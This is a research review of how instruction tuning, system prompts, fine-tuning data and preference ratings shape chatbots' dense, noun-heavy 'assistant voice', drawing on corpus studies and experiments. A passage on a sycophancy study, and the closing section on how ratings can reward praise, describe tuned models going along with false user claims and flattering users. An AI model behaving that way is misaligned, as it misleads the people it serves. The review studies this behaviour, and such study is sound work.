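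Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models to write in a dense, noun-heavy style. GPT-4o fits this description well, since it used more adjectives than the human authors and far fewer pronouns and contractions. Llama Instruct fits it only in part. It used more nominalizations than people did, but it also used more contractions, and its adjectives and prepositional phrases were near the human rate. GPT-4o has no public base model, so its larger departures from human writing could come from pretraining as well as tuning.

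The Llama base model also departed from human writing, but in the opposite direction from the tuned model. It used 27 percent more first person pronouns than the human writers, 29 percent more contractions and 17 percent fewer adjectives. Tuning made the model more informational, and because the base model was slightly too involved, this brought its pronoun and adjective rates closer to the human ones. The smaller Llama pair shows the same pattern. If web text imposed an informational style on everything a model writes, the base models should have been too informational.

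Texts that don't look human individually can still have a human-looking average. Llama base models tend to repeat themselves, and one continuation contained the name "Deborah" 308 times. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately distinguished base-model text from human text with about 75 percent accuracy. Classifiers that also used combinations of features did better, typically reaching 93 to 98 percent for the six models. Both kinds were less accurate on base models than on tuned ones.

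Vocabulary changed as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used words such as "camaraderie", "palpable" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people did, and certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The Llama base models were closest to human word choice, which Reinhart and colleagues take as a sign that tuning introduces these preferences. They counted only the 8,290 texts, out of an original 12,000, for which all six models gave a usable answer. According to *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025), models sometimes refused to continue violent or sexually explicit passages, so the sample probably underrepresents the coarsest human writing.

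### Measuring the distance from human style

Milička and colleagues, who also had models continue human texts, worked with Biber's dimensions instead of single features. They measured each model's departure against the drift within the human texts. For each of the six dimensions, they calculated

b = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

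They then combined the six values into one distance:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄² + b₅² + b₆²)

A model with a small B stays close to the human authors' style. Dividing by the standard error keeps dimensions on which people vary a lot from dominating the result. But the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same stylistic shift would produce a higher score in a larger collection. The scores are therefore better for ranking models on the same texts than for judging how large a shift would seem to a reader.

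Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a base model, came closest to human style in English. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two halves of a human text. Another base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did very well, especially on the third dimension, which runs from words that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "later", to explicit reference. Most other models became much more explicit than the human authors. Davinci-002's shifts on three other dimensions, including the first, were still statistically significant.

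Most of the 16 models were tuned, so the general drift towards the informational pole mainly reflects tuned models. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B can be compared directly with the untuned version, but it failed completely on some texts. Those texts all scored around −30 on the first dimension, about twice as far towards the informational pole as average academic prose. Such failures lower a model's average but reveal little about its style in the texts it continued successfully.

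In a second experiment, the researchers had models continue Czech texts. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech, so there was no true base model to compare. The finding that base models write like people so far applies only to English.

### The effect of a system prompt

A company can also change a model's voice without further training. Chatbot providers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue the same texts under two such prompts. One was a short request to continue in the same manner and style, and the other was a long, leaked ChatGPT prompt that began by identifying the model as ChatGPT.

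The long prompt changed the style considerably, and by a similar amount in every kind of text. GPT-3.5's style with the long prompt was closer to that of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. In English, GPT-3.5 also fell to near the bottom of the ranking for closeness to human style.

Some of this may be due to the wording and position of the request to continue. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, explain that the ChatGPT prompt contained no such request, so they added a brief one after each passage. When they put it before the passage instead, the model often refused and wrote only about half as much as intended. Still, the network's weights were identical in both conditions. Comparing a released chatbot with a base model therefore includes the effect of the chatbot's system prompt, which users rarely see.

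### Writing from a title or a description

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that having a model continue a 500-word sample mainly tests pretraining, because the sample already shows the patterns of the register. Chatbot users rarely provide such a sample. Two studies from 2026 show how models write without one.

*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 468,000 texts by people and 11 models in eight genres, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. The models received only a title and a genre. Tuned models got a request, such as to write the abstract of a paper with a certain title, while base models got a lead-in stating that the full text of the abstract followed.

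The models again overused nominalizations and "that" clauses as subjects, and the tuned versions generally did so more than the base versions. This is useful support for Reinhart and colleagues, because the models had no human passage to continue and no instruction to imitate one. Contractions were also among the most overused features across all models, which doesn't fit a purely informational style. Words such as "well" and "anyway" at the start of a sentence were among the most underused, although they are also rare in these kinds of human writing.

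Genre affected grammar more than whether a human or a model wrote the text. A model's news article was grammatically closer to a human's news article than to a recipe by the same model. Tuned models thus adapt to the type of text a user requests, and their informational habits have a modest additional effect. A chatbot's reply to a remark about tomatoes may sound like an encyclopedia partly because the model treats explanation as the appropriate genre.

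None of those genres is conversation. Nieth and colleagues included it, using recordings of everyday British talk along with academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. They gave seven open tuned models a description of the speakers, their relationship and their topics, and asked for a conversation of at least 400 words. To compare the results with the recordings, they represented each text by the frequencies of 67 features and used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In outline, its square is

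average similarity within the human texts + average similarity within the model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The distance is zero only if the two sets have the same distribution of features, so a model can't score well by matching human averages while writing every text the same way. Two random samples of human texts usually differed by no more than about 0.0025. All seven models were further than that from human texts in all five registers, and much further in conversation than in how-to articles.

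In conversation, all seven models were less involved than the recorded speakers on Biber's first dimension. They used more nouns, longer words, and more clauses like "the manner in which he was told", which are unusual in casual speech. This suggests that tuned models write conversation in an informational style, and it is better evidence than the generated phone calls. Giving the models up to three real conversations as examples helped only slightly.

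The experiment can't show where the style came from. Nieth and colleagues left out base models because such models tend not to follow instructions. They also started every reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have made the models more likely to write like assistants. Rewording the prompt changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

### Narrower style, and a study that found no effect of tuning

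Tuning might reduce the range of a model's style as well as shift its average. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, used a formal grammar to compare news text by two generations of models with *New York Times* articles. The newer, tuned models used a less varied grammar than the older, untuned ones, and an even less varied vocabulary, while the human articles from the two periods differed little. However, the newer models aren't tuned versions of the older ones. Their pretraining text also differs, and stricter selection of web pages could make a model less varied too.

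Nieth and colleagues found that generated texts varied less than human texts in four of their five registers. In the fifth, conversation, the generated texts varied more than the recordings. The models' dialogue was therefore too varied to describe well as a single narrow assistant voice, even though every model was too informational on average.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". The study compared how often 24 surface features, including headings, lists and phrases such as "delve into", appear in model output and in large collections of training text. Four models were available in both base and tuned versions, and in none of them did the two versions differ significantly in average overuse of these features.

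The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Average overuse rose from 8 to 105 times the baseline in OLMo-1B, from 4 to 11 times in Llama 3.2 3B and from 3 to 7 times in Mistral 7B. It fell only in Llama 3.1 8B, from 12 to 11 times. Differences this large can fail to reach significance when a few extreme features dominate the average. Headings account for more than four fifths of tuned OLMo's figure, and they are about 800 times rarer in the text used as OLMo's baseline than in the text used for the other models. The study doesn't measure nominalizations or most of the other grammatical features in Reinhart's results, so both studies could be right about different aspects of style.

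Mahapatra's explanation deserves more attention than the significance test. All 15 prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy, and a base model given "Write a detailed analysis" will probably continue with expository prose. On this account, much of a chatbot's style comes from people asking it for explanations, which elicits the explanatory writing it learned in pretraining.

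*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) gives a small example of tuning reducing chatbot habits rather than adding them. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on ten topics, the base version used 28 formatting features, such as headings and lists, and the tuned version used five. The base version also used four em dashes, which are often associated with chatbots, while the tuned version used none. Ten essays are too few to establish a general pattern, but in Mahapatra's larger sample, the base version of this model also had slightly higher average overuse.

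### How clean the comparison is

The continuation studies gave the base and tuned models different inputs. Reinhart and colleagues gave the Llama base models only the human passage, but told the tuned models to continue it in "the same style, tone, and diction". Milička and colleagues told their tuned models to write at least five thousand words and not to worry about facts.

A result for one model in the Milička study suggests that the input matters. A version of GPT-3.5 had gone through instruction tuning but could continue a text without any instruction, as a base model does. It stayed very close to human style when it chose tokens at random according to their estimated probabilities, but ranked second to last when it always chose the most probable token. Tuning evidently did not prevent this model from imitating human style, although its success depended on how it chose tokens, which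 made little difference for most of the other models.

The difference in input probably doesn't explain the whole gap between base and tuned models. Telling a model to match a passage's style should make it follow that style more closely, but the tuned models still departed from it. The results from Rallapalli and colleagues, who gave no such instruction, support the same conclusion. Eberstadt found that, in short dialogues, tuned replies shared more grammatical patterns than base replies did even with unrelated turns, which suggests that tuned replies contain more structure.

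A base model can also pick up chatbot phrasing from chatbot text in its pretraining data. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", steel made before atomic tests contaminated later production, because its training text ends in June 2021, well before ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the model in early 2025, so other researchers can no longer test it. Llama 3.1's training text runs to December 2023, when people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for a year. In Mahapatra's data, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into" among 13 models, relative to the baseline text. The phrase is so rare in that text that the ratio is unreliable, but a high rate is what one would expect if the model had been trained on chatbot answers.

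Such contamination would mean that Reinhart's and Milička's studies underestimate the effect of tuning. It would also make the human-like performance of the Llama base models more impressive, since they kept to the style of a human passage despite any chatbot text in their training data.

The comparison also can't show which part of instruction tuning causes the differences. According to Nieth and colleagues, Meta used supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference tuning for its recent Llama models, so a difference between the base and Instruct versions could come from the example answers, the raters' preferences or both. Reinhart points out that companies do not explain the exact steps and tasks they use. Open models with separately released stages, such as Olmo's base, instruct and reasoning versions, allow a finer comparison.

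Nieth and colleagues suggest that the amount of tuning might matter. Apertus, an open model tuned on about 4 million examples, was consistently closer to human style than Llama 3.3, which was tuned on over 10 million, in four registers but not in conversation. But the models also differ in pretraining text, architecture and preference tuning.

### What is left of the web-text explanation

The evidence indicates that web text alone does not give chatbots their informational voice. Base models trained on enormous amounts of news, advertising and reference material could continue a human text in something close to its own style. On several of Biber's features, the Llama base models' writing was more involved than the human writing it imitated. The shift towards dense, noun-heavy prose appeared in the tuned versions of the same models, whether or not they were given a human passage to continue.

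The results better fit the weaker claim that pretraining teaches a model many registers, including the language of encyclopedias and how-to pages, and instruction tuning makes the model use that language where people would not. If so, web text is a necessary source of the style but does not determine when it appears. This is compatible with the view of a base model as a mixture of speakers.

Mahapatra's account suggests that chatbots may write in an explanatory register because of the request itself, with tuning adding little. The continuation experiments don't rule this out for ordinary chatbot use, because they gave the base models a human passage rather than a user's message. A better test would give both versions an identical exchange in which someone makes a casual remark to a knowledgeable helper, then count the nouns, pronouns and pieces of advice in each reply. If both versions wrote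 dense prose, the situation would be the more likely cause, whereas if only the tuned version did, it would more likely be tuning. The dialogue experiment by Blevins and colleagues used identical input but didn't include these counts.

### Why these counts miss the eager tone

Biber's features include amplifiers such as "absolutely", which may signal enthusiasm. The tuned models GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B Instruct both used amplifiers at less than half the human rate. But in the generated phone calls, GPT-4 often began its turns with "absolutely".

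The task explains much of this contrast. A model continuing a news article has nobody to agree with and can sound eager only before the continuation begins. Some tuned Llama models did start with a phrase such as "Here is the continuation of the text", which Reinhart and colleagues treat as a side effect of the procedure. In Mahapatra's essays, no model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". These studies cannot test whether tuning makes models eager, because they measured text in which models had little opportunity to sound eager.

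In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word from models' answers and measured how thorough the answers remained. Seven tuned models lost between 14 and 48 percent of their comprehensiveness, while base models showed no systematic loss. Preventing the most fragile tuned model from opening with a phrase such as "Certainly!" reduced the comprehensiveness of its answers by 40 percent. This suggests that removing an eager opening can also change the informational content that follows, apparently because tuning taught that model to produce the two together. The experiment does not show how often models open this way or what in their training rewarded it.

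## Fine-tuning experiments that add or remove the assistant voice

Fine-tuning experiments can help show which part of instruction tuning changes a model's voice, because researchers choose the training examples. They can train a model on chatbot answers, tweets, or the user's side of a conversation, and see what happens to its voice.

### How example replies set a voice

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the example replies, with the user's messages as context. The model therefore learns one side of the conversation, in whatever style the writers of the replies used.

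A chatbot can use a phrase more often than its training examples do. Suppose it is fine-tuned on 1,000 replies, of which 300 begin with "Great question!" and the other 700 all begin differently. If the openings are unrelated to the users' messages, training pushes the probability of "Great question!" towards 30 percent after any message. A chatbot that picks its opening at random according to these probabilities will praise about three questions in ten. One that always picks the most probable opening will praise every question, because every other opening is far less probable.

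Replies about tomatoes and tax law push the model towards different words, but both can contain headings, numbered lists and closing offers of help, so the training effect of these habits accumulates across subjects. The model should therefore pick them up from few examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that in fine-tuning for mathematics and multi-step reasoning, improvements in style and formatting leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more.

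The opening also affects the rest of the reply, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A list is likely after "Here are some" but not after "Oh no".

### Who writes the examples

According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), developers in 2023 mostly took their fine-tuning examples from human annotators or from proprietary models such as GPT-4. Examples written by people aren't necessarily conversational. Someone hired to write a good answer to "How do I start running?" will probably write a paragraph of advice, and has no reason to include conversational responses such as "uh-huh".

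Copying another chatbot is cheaper, and its effects are easier to measure. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's original LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

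The table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests, before fine-tuning and after three different amounts of it. The last column compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | Before | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
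| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After 150 million tokens, the copy resembled ChatGPT on these measures almost as closely as ChatGPT resembled itself, but its knowledge didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, the smaller LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10 and the larger one's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowdworkers still rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning can improve factual answers if the examples are narrow enough. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the test raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27.

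This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can cause instruction-like phrasing, because the base model stayed the same and lists and summaries appeared when the examples changed. Gudibande and colleagues did not count compliments or offers of help, so the experiment provides little evidence about the eager tone.

Grammatical patterns also pass from one model to another. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which "teacher" model had written the training examples for a smaller "student". Shared word sequences were an unreliable clue, but recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, worked better because students favored the same ones as their teachers. A chatbot's dense noun phrases could therefore pass to another model even if the two models' answers share few exact phrases.

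Training one model on another's answers makes it harder to tell which stage of training produced a habit. Lin and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT uses so many lists because raters liked them and its reward model learned to favor them. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers picks up the lists through supervised fine-tuning alone, even if its developers never collected any ratings.

### Which words tuning changes

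The same study by Lin and colleagues measured how tuning changed the model's output, token by token. The tuned model answered a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

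Across 1,000 requests, 77.7 percent of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2 percent were in the base model's top three. In three pairs of models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, 5 to 7 percent of tokens were shifted. Many of these were signs of the assistant voice, including "Thank", "glad", the "Great" of "Great question", the "Here" of "Here are some", the number that starts a list and the beginning of "Remember". Others were part of apologies and refusals. The differences were largest near the start of a reply. Tokens that stated facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, were mostly unshifted.

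Two of the three tuned models had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. Lin and colleagues give "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" as examples of words that shifted often in all three pairs. These words fit lists, explanations and refusals, but none is praise. The result therefore links supervised fine-tuning more firmly with instruction-like phrasing than with eagerness.

The small percentages also understate how much tuning changes a reply, because at every position the base model was given the text the tuned model had already written. After "Thank you for asking!", even a base model is likely to continue as an assistant would, but it might never have begun that way. Tuning could also make prose denser without shifting any tokens by the study's definition, for instance if nouns that the base model ranked second became the tuned model's first choice throughout a reply. The study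 is therefore compatible with Reinhart's finding that tuned models overuse nominalizations.

If a few stylistic words account for much of the assistant voice, a base model should be able to act as an assistant without further training. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting a system prompt and three example exchanges before each request. The example replies opened by addressing the question in an engaging way, listed points where appropriate, and ended with a friendly summary. For comparison, they also tried examples with plain answers, such as "Solar energy, wind energy".

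GPT-4 rated how engaging the answers were, from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters scored 3.23 with plain examples and 4.65 with styled ones, close to the 4.70 of Meta's own chat version. The base model's average answer also grew from 87 words to 200. Only the styled examples came with a system prompt, which may explain some of the difference, and "engaging" is less specific than "eager". But the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so it could already produce an assistant-like voice when given a cue.

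Later studies limited the claim about ability more than the claim about style:

- *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on more base models. Most fell short of their tuned versions, and they did much worse on a user's second message, possibly because the examples contained only single exchanges.
- *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the simple, surface-level part of tuning was enough for safety and detoxification, but left a gap on tests of mathematics and truthfulness.
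- *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how long a program has to be to adapt a model to a task. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but often only with a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After later training, less than a kilobyte was enough.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison for models trained on mathematics and reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning changed both what the models wrote and how they presented it. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens, and those were closely tied to calculation and tracking constraints. This is some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a major source of the assistant's phrasing, although answers to math problems give models little opportunity to be conversational.

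### Choosing a character

A rival account holds that a model learns who is speaking as well as which phrases to use. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes one version, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues. On this account, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This extends the view of a base model as a mixture of speakers.

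The two accounts differ on what a model should learn beyond its examples. If a model only copies its examples, training it on patient, expert answers that contain no offers of help should not make it start offering help. On the character account, it might start offering help, because the examples suggest a helpful professional and such people often offer help in the pretraining text.

In *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no assistant replies and no direct information about the Assistant, but the Assistant took on traits from characters who resembled it. This result is hard to explain as copying, and a model's manner can evidently change through training on text in which no chatbot speaks.

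*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for the Assistant character in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. The researchers instructed models to play various roles and turned the activations for each role into a vector, so that they could map the roles and locate the Assistant among them. According to the summary in *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant's default position was near helpful professional roles. That would fit a polite, explanatory voice, but it does not show how often the Assistant praises a question.

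*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested agreement with the user more directly, by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers stated a wrong answer as fact in the prompt, then measured how strongly individual attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) pushed the model towards it. The heads responsible already existed in the base model, but the ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 before tuning.

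Selecting the ten strongest heads from the tuned model exaggerates that gap, since some will have ranked high partly by chance. A fairer comparison is probably across all the early heads that carried the opinion, where effects were about a third larger after tuning. The heads that retrieve the right answer barely changed. Tuning therefore seems to have amplified an existing tendency to go along with a claim, as the character account predicts. But accepting a false statement is different from calling someone's tomato patch wonderful. The base model may also have learned some of this tendency from chatbot answers in its pretraining text.

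If the Assistant is one character among many, developers should be able to choose another. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a way to do this, using 11 personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote a description, trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and then fine-tuned it on text in which it reflects on its own character. They started from instruction-tuned models, so their method changes an existing assistant voice rather than creating one from a base model.

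The two accounts could both be right, because they explain different findings. Frequent phrases in the training examples explain why so many replies begin with the same few words. The idea that the model takes on a character explains changes in its replies that do not appear in the examples. The decisive experiment for the eager tone would be to train a base model on helpful replies with every compliment, thank-you and offer removed. If the model still sounded warm, the warmth would have to come from the character.

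### Training toward a spoken style

Other researchers have tried to move models away from the written assistant style. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) reports getting a conversational tone from only 100 examples. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rewrote the answers to sound conversational. One rewritten answer began, "Well, the pool closed down in 1967". The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model and two OpenAI models on these answers.

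They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

By this measure, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised GPT-4o mini's share of conversational answers from 29.4 to 90.8 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 45.6 to 90.1 percent. The small Llama was less consistent. With 100 examples, its score ranged from 23 to 95 percent depending on the training settings, and passed 90 percent in only 3 of 18 combinations.

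The formula rewards short words and short sentences, so a children's encyclopedia could score well, and "uh-huh" counts the same as any other two-syllable word. The researchers had also used this score to select the training answers, accepting only those at 75 or above, so the models were trained to do well on the same measure used to evaluate them. The sample answers do sound more like talk, though. Before training, GPT-4o mini explained that a software pipeline "automates the process of integrating code changes". Afterwards it wrote that the pipeline "just automates the boring stuff". The later wording is less informational, although the model is still explaining something.

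In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 80 requests and asked people to rate the answers both as text and as audio, on a scale from 0 to 2. Helpfulness averaged 1.95 in both forms. The score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, and the score for amount of information fell from 1.72 to 1.59, mostly because listeners found that the answers were too long and contained too much information.

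The researchers then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who could only hear the replies, and used them to preference-tune two open models, Falcon 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B Instruct. They also wrote a prompt, based on advice for radio journalists, instructing the models to use simple words and no lists. If an answer needed many steps, the model was supposed to give the first few and ask whether the user was ready for more. When the models had both the prompt and the training, listeners preferred the new replies or called a tie in an average of 76.2 percent of comparisons.

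*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that brevity is only part of what makes speech easy to follow. A prompt for spoken style cut the average reply from 326 words to 66 but raised the model's score on a test of spoken answers only from 2.91 to 2.94. Adding further training raised the score to 3.44, although the replies grew to 78 words.

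All of these replies still come from an assistant answering requests. *When Detection Fails* (2025) instead trained GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models on human-written tweets. Each example paired a request for a casual tweet on a given topic with a human tweet as the reply. After training, the models' tweets were much closer to people's on Biber's features. GPT-4o had already been instruction-tuned, so that tuning had not permanently removed its ability to write informally. However, the requests asked for a casual style, so the experiment measured imitation rather than the default voice.

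Training can also teach a model to write the user's side of a conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that chatbots make unrealistically cooperative users because developers train them to be good assistants. They state what they want clearly, whereas people tend to reveal their intentions bit by bit. In the paper's example of a coding problem, the simulated user based on GPT-4o is so direct that the assistant can easily solve the task. The researchers therefore trained a separate model, UserLM-8b, to play the user. The need for a separate model supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning teaches only one side of a conversation.

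### Speech data that begins as text

Even for voice assistants, much of the training data consists of chatbot text. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *UltraVoice* that developers built common collections of spoken dialogue by running written chats through text-to-speech software. Their own collection has 833 hours of audio and varies the emotion, speed, volume and accent of the voice, but it is also based on a written dialogue collection, and GPT-4o wrote most of the replies.

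Reused answers can pass stock phrases from one model to another. When Tu and colleagues reused answers from an earlier collection for some general questions, they first had to remove phrases such as "I'm mini omni", the name of another model. A stock compliment would be harder to spot because it isn't obviously wrong, and a new model could learn it along with the answer.

*AzeroS* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Tencent, is designed to let a text chatbot understand speech while keeping its written voice. The researchers gave transcripts of speech to the chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and recorded its replies. They then trained small connecting modules, leaving the chatbot's own weights unchanged, so that it would give the same replies when it received the audio.

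Developers sometimes leave out features of speech on purpose. In the synthetic dialogues of *DuplexGen*, fillers make up 3.50 percent of the user's words but only 0.38 percent of the assistant's, because the researchers wanted the assistant to deliver information clearly. A model trained on these dialogues will learn that assistants hesitate much less than users.

The researchers kept some of the small words of conversation. They showed 248 people parts of a user's turn and asked whether an assistant should keep listening, give a backchannel such as "uh-huh", or start to speak. People chose backchannels more often in cooperative tasks such as tutoring. They may well want an assistant that says "uh-huh" at the right time but never says "um". If so, part of the gap between chatbots and human speakers is a design decision that users would support.

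### Model judges and what counts as natural

Developers who generate synthetic conversations at scale often have another model judge their quality. For *Spoken DialogSum*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 add hesitations, fillers and backchannels to scripted everyday dialogues, using Switchboard excerpts as a guide. GPT-4o mini then rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. Separately, 12 students rated how natural short audio clips sounded.

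| Dialogues | Naturalness (model) | Flow (model) | Coherence (model) | Naturalness (listeners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scripts | 3.86 | 4.13 | 4.59 | Not rated |
| Switchboard | 4.25 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 3.61 |
| Rewritten scripts | 4.81 | 4.15 | 4.49 | 3.64 |

The model judge rated the imitation well above the real phone calls in Switchboard for naturalness, so it can't have been measuring resemblance to real calls. It seems to have given higher scores to tidier speech, with enough "um"s to sound spoken but without the false starts and unfinished thoughts of an actual call. Averaged over the three qualities, it even scored the original scripts above Switchboard, although the scripts have no hesitations or backchannels.

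The listeners rated the synthetic and real conversations almost equally, but their scores are not a direct check on the model's. The listeners judged audio for rhythm and signs of synthesis, while the model processed text. Switchboard's old telephone recordings also scored much lower for sound quality, which may have lowered their naturalness rating. Listeners also have idealized standards, and gave their highest naturalness score, 4.06, to clips from the television series *Friends*.

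Judges that classify conversations as real or synthetic can also be too lenient. *OSynth* tested GPT-5.4 on 100 meeting transcripts, half of them synthetic. The model classified all 50 real meetings correctly, but it also classified 41 of the 50 synthetic ones as real. People who correctly spotted synthetic excerpts mentioned overly explicit agendas, unusually clean changes of topic and almost no overlapping speech. A judge that rewards flow and coherence would count this excessive order as a strength.

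Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, compared model judges with the speakers' own opinions. The first recordings came from CANDOR, a collection of long video chats between strangers who later rated how the conversation had gone. The best judge's scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.32. In a second set of recordings, callers booked or changed flights with a person or with one of four AI systems. Human raters agreed 86.7 percent of the time about which agent sounded more human. Always choosing the shorter conversation matched their majority view in 60.4 percent of cases. Most model judges did no better, and the best matched it in 67.2 percent.

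These judges were open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Stronger models do better at some versions of the task, such as picking out the human dialogue from a pair. But a judge that can detect a synthetic conversation may still rate it as more natural than a human one.

Developers use such scores to decide which conversations to keep for training. A filter based on GPT-4o mini's ratings would favor the rewritten scripts over genuine phone calls, and a model trained on the filtered data would learn the kind of speech that GPT-4o mini rates highly. Using human judges might not prevent this. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a model filled in one speaker's missing turns in recorded conversations. For the casual chats in CANDOR, human raters often preferred the model's version to what the person had said.

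## How ratings can reward an eager tone

If raters even slightly prefer praise, preference tuning can make a model praise people much more often. A little mathematics shows why. The evidence on whether raters do prefer praise is mixed.

### From choices to rewards to replies

Preference tuning usually assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how it works for chatbots. Each reply has a hidden reward r, and a rater's choice between replies A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

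P(rater picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function converts the difference between the rewards of two responses, A and B, into the chance that a rater prefers A. If the rewards are equal, that chance is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 percent, and if higher by 3, it is 95 percent. A reward model learns to assign the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

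Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

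new probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies to a message add up to 1. A smaller β gives the rewards more influence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same solution.

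### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot opens 2 percent of its replies with praise, such as "What a wonderful project!" When raters compare a praising reply with an equally good plain one, they pick the praise 57.4 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is

log(0.574 ÷ 0.426) = 0.30

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.30 ÷ 0.1), or about 20. (Z is the same for both kinds of reply, so it cancels out.) The odds rise from 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204, to 0.41, which is a share of 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or about 29 percent. A slight preference among raters has made praise more than 14 times as common.

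The result depends heavily on β. The table gives the share of praising replies after training, in percent, always starting from 2 percent.

| Raters pick the praising reply | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% of the time | 2.4 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 57.4% of the time | 3.6 | 29 | 89 |
| 64% of the time | 6.1 | 87 | over 99.9 |

Researchers use values in this range. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 with DPO, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

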